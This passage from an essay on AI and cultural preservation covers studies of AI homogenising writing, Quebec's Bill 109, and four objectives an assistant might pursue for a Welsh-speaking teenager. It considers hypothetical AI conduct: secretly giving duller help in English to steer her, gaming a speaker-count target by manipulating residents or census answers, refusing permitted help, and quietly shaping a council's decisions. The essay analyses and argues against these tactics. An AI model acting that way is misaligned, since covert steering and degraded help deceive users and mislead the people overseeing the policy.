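The evidence that AI changed what people chose to write about is much weaker. The model's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi. Sushi appeared in three of the 36 texts Indians wrote with AI and in none of the 24 they wrote without it. Christmas, always the first festival the model suggested, was hardly more popular with AI than without. The statistical tests of similarity also overstate how certain the results are. They treat 2,784 pairs of texts written without AI as separate observations, but only 53 people wrote those texts, and each text appears in dozens of pairs.

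Sakai and colleagues improved on this design by letting people write in their native languages. In their study, 86 Japanese and 89 American full-time workers each wrote three difficult emails to a supervisor, one without AI, one by editing a blunt AI draft, and one by editing an indirect and apologetic AI draft. Without AI, the Japanese used significantly more indirect and apologetic expressions than the Americans. The blunt draft cut their use of these by 3.7 per 100 words, while the indirect draft changed it by only 0.2. The Americans' use changed by 4.9 with the indirect draft and 0.5 with the blunt one. The influence can therefore run in both directions, and staff at an American firm that adopted a Japanese assistant might apologise more.

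Most of this result follows from how little people edited. On average, more than 85 percent of the words in the emails they submitted came from the draft. An email sent almost unchanged will differ from the sender's usual style about as much as the draft did, whatever she was thinking. Sakai and colleagues also chose the drafts that contrasted most strongly. For one email, the blunt draft came from a request in English and Japanese participants read it in translation, so a Japanese office worker typing in Japanese would probably get a draft closer to her own style.

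In experiments like these, AI clearly makes texts more alike, but it is less clear whether it has done so in ordinary life. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, re-examined Liu's earlier finding that conservatives' comments on the discussion site Reddit had become more alike after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They found that the measure responded mostly to comment length. When they replaced every comment with a random one of the same length, 81 percent of the apparent effect remained. After correcting for length, they found no such change in 6 million Reddit comments, and no sign that 575,000 answers on technical and other Stack Exchange forums had become more uniform in the way the uncorrected measure suggested.

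Liu and Shu's criticism does little to weaken the findings of Agarwal and colleagues, who compared groups writing at the same time and at similar lengths, and used a different type of measure. Liu and Shu rated none of the studies of that kind as at risk. But their corrected results are a reason not to assume that what happens in a half-hour experiment has already happened to public writing. Liu and Shu studied only English-language forums, where many people write partly because they enjoy arguing and may have little use for a draft.

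### From a changed email to a lost culture

None of this research followed a small culture. India has more than a billion people and Japan more than 120 million, and neither Hindi nor Japanese is in danger. The experiments also measured only what people wrote in one sitting. A Japanese employee who sends one blunt email may apologise as much as ever in the next. A change in style isn't yet a loss, and she might even be glad to have been more direct. Sakai and colleagues say they can't tell whether participants noticed the mismatch and accepted it or missed it.

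Patten's test of cultural continuity suggests looking instead at whether existing members control how children and newcomers join the culture. An assistant that drafts adults' emails barely affects that control, but an AI tutor that talks with children for two hours a day might weaken it, even if the tutor speaks perfect French, unless the children's teachers can choose what it teaches and correct it. To find out, researchers would have to follow children with such tutors and similar children without them until they were raising families. They may not find enough children without tutors, since many will use the tools at home whatever their school decides.

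Damage of this kind could also take a long time to appear. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) compares today's AI to the German forests that eighteenth-century officials replanted in neat rows for timber. Yields rose and other countries copied the method, and only generations later did the soil fail and the trees begin to die. If the analogy holds, a few years without visible damage are little reassurance. The analogy fits less well in another respect, because a forester decided for the whole forest, while each writer decides separately whether to accept a convenient sentence from AI. Those separate choices create a collective action problem only if the writers regret the combined result.

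### Quebec's law on finding French-language content

Quebec has already legislated about streaming, another technology that its people choose to use. In May 2025 Mathieu Lacombe, then culture minister, introduced Bill 109, saying that "the more digital technology advances, the more our culture recedes". According to BNN Bloomberg's *Quebec targets streaming giants with new bill on French-language content* (2025), the legislature adopted it unanimously that December, and the province can now set minimum levels of French-language content for platforms such as Netflix and Spotify.

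The law aims at what officials call discoverability, meaning how easily people come across something they weren't looking for. According to the Gouvernement du Québec's leaflet *Loi affirmant la souveraineté culturelle du Québec*, the new law adds to Quebec's charter of rights a right to find and have access to cultural works originally made in French. The law covers services that stream video, music and other audio. According to the official text from Publications du Québec, it also covers makers of televisions and connected devices, whose menus must give access to platforms that meet the French-content rules. The law leaves the actual French-content levels to regulations.

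The law's future is uncertain. Cassels' *Quebec Passes Bill 109* (2025), a law firm's summary, says the government had not set a date for the law to take effect when it passed. It still had not taken effect in late August 2026, when the Canadian legal scholar Geist (2026), in *Why Ottawa Will Likely Join the U.S.*, predicted that somebody would challenge it in court and that the federal government would almost surely support the challenge. He thinks the law intrudes on federal authority over broadcasting. The override clause could not protect the law from that objection, because it concerns the division of powers rather than rights. French-language content on American streaming services had also become an issue in Canada's trade dispute with the United States. But the Parti Québécois, now in power, wants to go further. Plante's *Le PQ viserait à imposer 30 % de contenu francophone aux grandes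 plateformes* (2026) reports that the party proposed during the campaign to require 30 percent French-language content on large platforms.

The law places its duties on companies, most of them foreign, so in form it is an external protection. But in an information sheet on the bill, the Gouvernement du Québec gave as one reason for it that Quebecers had themselves changed how they consume culture as platforms and connected devices multiplied. Levy suggested judging France's Toubon law by whose behaviour worried the legislators, and by that test Bill 109 is partly about members. Like the sign rule, it is meant to influence what French speakers want by changing what they see.

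Whether it also limits users depends on how companies comply. Suppose a film service offers 10,000 titles, 500 of them in French, and a regulation requires 30 percent of the catalogue to be French. The service could add about 3,570 French titles, and its customers would lose nothing unless it raised prices to pay for them. It could instead drop about 8,330 titles in other languages, leaving 500 French films out of some 1,670. Camille would then have far less to watch and no additional French films. A small service might prefer to leave Quebec. A rule about what appears on the home screen would restrict her less, because it moves English films further down the page but she can still find one by typing its name.

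If regulators prevent the easy kind of compliance, the law limits companies a good deal and users very little. Camille can still scroll past every French song. This makes the law much easier to justify than the school rule, but less certain to work. It may also come late, because its drafters had in mind services that play films and music. If Camille asks a chatbot what to watch, it may name three films without showing her a menu, and it isn't clear that the law would cover the chatbot.

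## What an AI objective that guards cultures would have to specify

A law like Quebec's sets out what a company's catalogue or menu must offer. A government, company or community could go further and make protecting a culture part of an AI system's objective, the outcome its developers train or instruct it to bring about. A capable system would then find ways to protect the culture that nobody had thought of, so a badly worded objective could do much more damage than a badly worded quota for French films.

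Suppose Nia is fifteen and lives in north-west Wales. She speaks Welsh with her parents and English with most of her friends. Her school accepts written work in either language, and she has done most of hers in Welsh. She asks an AI assistant to help her do all of it in English, because she hopes to study medicine in Manchester.

The assistant could supply equally good help in both languages and leave the choice to her. It could try to persuade her, by openly giving her reasons to keep up her written Welsh. It could refuse to help in English and tell her so. Or it could steer her without her knowledge, for example by making its English explanations a little duller than its Welsh ones. What it did would depend on which of these objectives it had:

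- to keep up a measurable quantity, such as the number of speakers
- to keep the culture's present character
- to keep members able to continue or revise their culture
- to carry out decisions that the group makes by its own procedures

This division into four, and the verdicts on each, are the author's own and not any philosopher's or developer's.

### Keeping up a number

A numerical target is the easiest objective to state and check, and governments already use them. Wales, for example, aims to have a million Welsh speakers by 2050. Someone who values a language for itself, regardless of who speaks it, might want an AI system to pursue such a target. Taylor defends policies that create new members of a community, so a follower of Taylor might want this too, although Taylor would rule out any method that infringed a fundamental liberty.

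An AI system might have the objective of raising the share of people who speak Welsh every day in a valley of 1,000 from 40 to 50 percent. It could teach Welsh to 100 people, which would take years. It could also reach 50 percent without teaching anyone Welsh, by helping 200 English speakers find jobs and houses elsewhere, which would leave 400 Welsh speakers among 800 people.

If the target were the number of speakers instead of their share, the system would score better by keeping Welsh speakers in the valley. It could mention fewer courses at English universities, or dwell on the rents in Manchester. If the number came from a census, the system could encourage people to overstate their Welsh. A designer would have to think of each tactic before forbidding it. Human officials with the same target are less dangerous, because they can't talk privately to every teenager in the valley each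 evening.

Refusal would work poorly in Nia's case because she could open another company's assistant a minute later. Open persuasion might fail too. Secretly steering her would probably produce the most Welsh essays, because she would have no reason to switch. Kukathas relies on people's freedom to leave to protect them from their groups, but here that freedom makes secret steering more effective than the open methods.

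### Keeping the present character

Margalit and Halbertal come closest to supporting the second objective, because they value a culture for making its members who they are, even when it gives them few choices. Kymlicka would reject it, because a system that kept Quebec's character as it was in 1955 would have worked against the Quiet Revolution.

A system can't keep a culture as it is without a description of it. *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture* (Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh, 2025) criticises the descriptions researchers use in cultural alignment, the effort to make AI models fit particular societies. These include facts about landmarks, generalisations such as "Singaporeans value being on time", and answers to surveys about values. The paper objects that this approach treats a culture as a sum of data points and leaves the model to define what fitting a culture means. It borrows the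 anthropologist Clifford Geertz's example of a twitch and a wink, which are the same eyelid movement but mean different things. Similarly, a model could list every Welsh festival and still fail to recognise that a grandmother is speaking very formal Welsh as a joke.

Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025), in *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, show that how a model portrays a culture also depends on how it is asked. They had GPT-4o answer 72 two-option survey questions as someone from the United States, China, Japan or India would, and compared its answers with those of real people. For China, the similarity score was 0.60 when the model had to choose at once and 0.68 when it reasoned first, but this is weak evidence of a difference because the margins of error overlap. The effect was clearer when the model was given open-ended tasks, such as writing an editorial on the same question. About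 40 percent of its answers for China then fitted neither option, compared with under 2 percent when it had to choose.

These criticisms count heavily against the second objective. A system that aimed to match a survey from 2025 would treat every later change of mind as an error to correct. It would also tend to support the members who described the culture to the researchers, and those members are more likely to be established leaders than reformers.

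Both papers propose giving users more influence. Orlowski and colleagues want answers that reflect the context and intent in a user's own request, and think one can judge cultural alignment only in particular conversations. Bravansky and colleagues want a two-way process in which people's use of a system helps shape it. Neither paper discusses what a system should do when a group and its members disagree. In practice, both proposals would probably favour Nia, since she is making the request. But if most of her generation asked for English, a system that adapted to its users would follow them, and older people who saw this as the end of their culture would have little say.

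Under the second objective, the assistant's response to Nia would depend on who described Welsh culture and when. If they described children from Welsh-speaking homes as doing their schoolwork in Welsh, the assistant would appeal to tradition or refuse. It would simply help her if they described bilingual teenagers as switching languages as they please.

### Keeping members able to continue or revise their culture

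The third objective would suit Kymlicka best, and probably Habermas too, because both want people to be able to reconsider the culture they inherit.

The closest proposal for AI is *Positive Alignment*, by Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic writing in a personal capacity. They argue that developers have concentrated on preventing harm and should also build systems that help people flourish. Because societies disagree about what flourishing is, they want developers to focus partly on preserving "the conditions necessary for any moral community to deliberate and evolve". They add that this requires values that at least don't rule out liberty and pluralism. They accept that some traditions put collective stability first, and that the designers of an AI system have to choose between values that are fundamentally opposed.

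This is the most attractive of the four objectives, but it leaves unclear whose ability to continue or revise the culture matters. If Nia and most of her classmates write only in English, there may be nobody in twenty years who can teach physics in Welsh. A younger child who wanted to continue in Welsh would then be unable to, because the older ones had used their freedom to change. A system can't fully protect both the older students' freedom to change and the younger child's freedom to continue, so its developers would have to decide how much one member's freedom may limit another's.

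A capable system could also satisfy this objective badly. It could keep options open by discouraging any choice that was hard to undo, such as a family's move to Manchester. Or it could preserve the option of Welsh only on a screen, with a complete archive and an always-available tutor, while no two people in the valley spoke it to each other.

If the system interpreted the objective sensibly, it would rely on supply and perhaps a little open persuasion. It would help Nia in English as well as it could and keep its Welsh just as good. It might also tell her once that written Welsh is hard to pick up again after a long gap.

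Laukkonen and colleagues offer a useful test of how far such persuasion may go. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which a user authorises a system to help her act on her own longer-term goals, from imposition, in which someone else sets the goals. If Nia had told the assistant in September that she wanted to treat patients in Welsh one day, it could fairly remind her of this in March. If she had never mentioned such a goal, a reminder every evening would be closer to nagging on someone else's behalf.

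### Carrying out the group's decisions

The fourth objective has the advantage that nobody at an AI company has to decide what Welsh culture is. Kukathas could accept it for an association whose members are free to leave. Taylor and Seymour could accept it for a people that governs itself, as long as its decisions respected fundamental rights.

Laukkonen and colleagues describe how local communities or professional bodies could write their norms into modules that fit around a general-purpose model. A parent, for example, could buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity. To keep one group's values from dominating, they would let groups "fork and exit", which in software means copying a system and developing the copy separately. That helps a faction that dislikes the majority's module, but not a fifteen-year-old who dislikes the package her parents bought. They also say that "individual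 users and communities" should decide what a system aims at, as if the two would agree. They ask who has the standing to define flourishing and when a system may resist what a user wants, but leave both questions open. Their account of these new institutions doesn't say what should happen when a member objects to her own community's module.

A system with this objective could go wrong by carrying out a community's decisions too well. A village council might vote that families should speak only Welsh at home, and the vote would have little effect, because few people would inform on their neighbours. An AI assistant in every kitchen could enforce it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, makes a similar point about much greater abuses. It notes that people seizing power illegitimately have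 historically needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate, and that AI could do the work of those who refuse. It says Claude should refuse such work too. Neighbours' reluctance to inform is the same kind of check on a village council, and it would be a loss if software removed it.

A system could also influence the decisions it was supposed to follow. If it drafted a motion, briefed the councillors and reminded only the supporters to attend, it would be carrying out its own decision.

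Nia's school accepts work in either language, so under this objective the assistant would help her in English. If the governors had voted to require history essays in Welsh, an assistant provided by the school would refuse to help with an English one and tell her why. But the refusal should cover only what the governors control. They have no authority over her messages to friends, and neither does "the Welsh-speaking community", which holds no meeting where it could decide this.

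### Why secret steering is different

A legislature that refuses Camille a place at an English school at least tells her parents. They can sue, complain to a newspaper, vote for another party or pay for a private school. If an assistant secretly steered Nia, she could do none of these things, because she wouldn't know it was happening.

Secrecy would also mislead the people in charge. If the assistant made English a little less pleasant to use, pupils would hand in more Welsh essays. The governors might then renew the policy because they thought pupils preferred Welsh, when the policy itself had caused the increase.

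Anthropic's guidance clearly rules out this kind of steering. Askell and colleagues write that Claude should not give weaker help than someone asked for while implying that it is doing its best. If it declines all or part of a task, it should say so, though it need not give its reasons. It should never influence people in ways that bypass their reason.

They do allow an open restriction that suits a language policy. By default, Claude replies in the user's language, but an "operator" (a company or person who builds a product on Claude) may stop users from changing the language. A Welsh-medium school could provide an assistant that answered only in Welsh. If the school's wishes conflicted with Nia's, Claude would generally follow the school's, unless this meant harming her, deceiving her or withholding information in a way that damaged her interests. It would still have to tell her what it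 couldn't help with, so she could look elsewhere.

These rules work well for a school with an open policy but less well for a self-governing community. Askell and colleagues judge an operator's unusual instructions by whether they make sense for a legitimately operating business. An airline that tells Claude not to discuss the weather can easily meet that test. But a First Nation's council has reasons that aren't commercial, and its citizens did not choose it the way customers choose an airline.

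Askell and colleagues also say that Claude should respect users' right to decide matters "within their own life and purview". An adult's choice of language clearly qualifies, but a fifteen-year-old's is less clear because her parents and school have some say over her education. Anthropic requires users of its own app to be over 18, but Askell and colleagues expect Claude to talk with younger people anyway and ask it to use sensible judgment with them.

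OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version organised around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of them is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Another is care, which includes following relevant social and professional norms.

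These two values could conflict in Nia's case. Respect for her agency favours helping her in English, while the norm in her village may be that children from Welsh-speaking homes write in Welsh. The right response would depend on whether that norm counted as relevant to a request about her own homework. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. A request like Nia's would make a better example, especially if the village's norm had strong support and she had a good reason to depart from it.

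### Conditions for limiting a member's choices

If a community wants an AI system to limit what its members can do, somebody has to authorise the limit, and it should be a named body that already has authority over the matter, as school governors have over schoolwork. A survey in which 80 percent of residents wanted teenagers to write in Welsh would be evidence of opinion, but not a decision. A model's own estimate of what the culture requires would be an even weaker basis for a limit. Parents are a special case because they can limit a young child's use of an assistant without claiming to act for a culture, though their authority shrinks as the child grows up.

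Nia has no vote for the governors, so she needs some other way to object. If she could appeal only to the governors, she would be complaining to the people who made the rule, which is the weakness Justice White saw in the *Santa Clara* ruling. An outside body such as the local education authority could hear her instead. The school could also publish how many pupils had asked for an exemption, which would tell parents more than a general statement of support. The assistant should not report her to anyone for asking.

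The limit has to be open and reversible. One way to do this is to have it expire after five years, as Canada's override clause does, but a limit that began when Nia was eleven would then last until she was sixteen. Although the governors can change a setting in an afternoon, she would still have lost years in which she might have learned to write well in English, so a one-year term would be more suitable.

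The objective would also have to specify how easily Nia can leave the assistant. Turning it off should not lower her standing in her school or community. It should also be practical, which it would not be if the assistant held three years of her notes in a form she couldn't take with her. If switching is easy, though, a determined teenager can escape the limit altogether. Someone who thinks Welsh-speaking families face a collective action problem may reply that a limit everyone can escape will solve nothing. That may be true, but then they want a binding rule for everyone, and they should ask a legislature for it openly instead of hoping a software setting will achieve the same thing.

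### Whether a developer may decide for itself

Developers can't avoid influencing cultures, because an assistant has to answer in some language and offer some examples before others. Kymlicka made the same point about states. Askell and colleagues recognise the scale of this influence and want Claude to avoid contributing to a "homogenization of views". They suggest imagining that 1,000 people have sent the same message, since an answer to all of them is more like a policy than a single choice. They use this exercise mainly to weigh the risk of misuse, but it also applies to Nia's case. A human tutor who helps one girl write in English hardly affects Welsh, but a popular assistant may be helping most of the girls in the county.

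That is a good reason for a developer to make its AI work as well in Welsh as in English, much as Patten thinks a state should give comparable help to each language, but it doesn't give the developer authority to make Nia use Welsh.

An elected legislature claims that authority because voters can remove it, opponents can argue with it in public and courts can review at least some of what it does. Quebec's claim is open to dispute, since Camille had no vote and neither did many newcomers. A company's claim is much weaker. Its customers can leave, but the people who care most about Welsh may never have been customers. It also makes rules for hundreds of languages without being accountable to the speakers of any of them.

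Laukkonen and colleagues call it a democratic deficit that a handful of scientists largely decide the values of the leading models. They point out that models already mildly chide their users, and they warn that central control of such chiding could amount to cultural engineering. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it wants AI that more people can "help shape".

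Both companies have asked the public for advice. Laukkonen and colleagues report that Anthropic worked with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project to recruit a representative group of 1,000 people, who drafted principles that researchers then used to train a model. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and changed parts of its Model Spec, though it rejected some proposals as too risky. Such exercises are worthwhile, but they can hardly represent small cultures. About half a million people in Wales can speak Welsh, roughly one in 15,000 of the world's population, so a representative world sample of 1,000 people would most likely include none of them.

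Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, want people to have a right to real power over AI, including its objectives and the use of their data. They adapt a "ladder" of public participation. On its lowest rung, people are consumers who may fill in an optional survey. On the next, a company takes limited feedback but keeps control of the training data and the model's behaviour. They also warn against "participation-washing", which means inviting people to take part without letting them decide anything. Their account describes the gap between a company and a legislature well. But they give the right to "individuals and communities" together, and Nia's case arises because the individual and the community want different things.

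A company can also change its rules more easily than a legislature can. *Claude’s Constitution*, in the version on Anthropic's website in late November 2026, describes itself as the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz agrees that it is too early to make the document hard to amend, but criticises Anthropic for leaving open how amendment will work. A community that relied on a company to protect its language would need to know who could withdraw that protection and how much warning its members would get.

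A developer has a stronger justification for applying a limit when a legitimate body has set it, much as a publisher does for supplying the textbooks a school board has ordered. But a government order doesn't by itself make a limit legitimate. Laukkonen and colleagues give the example of China, where the law requires generative AI to conform to values set by the Communist Party.

Askell and colleagues suggest three tests of whether a use of power is legitimate: whether the process is fair, whether anyone can hold those in power to account, and whether those in power act openly. The tests are meant for elections and coups, but they suit smaller cases too. If Nia's governors had voted in public that pupils must write history essays in Welsh, and she could appeal to someone else, an assistant could reasonably follow their rule. If the same governors told it to make its English explanations duller,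 they would fail the test of openness, and the developer should refuse.
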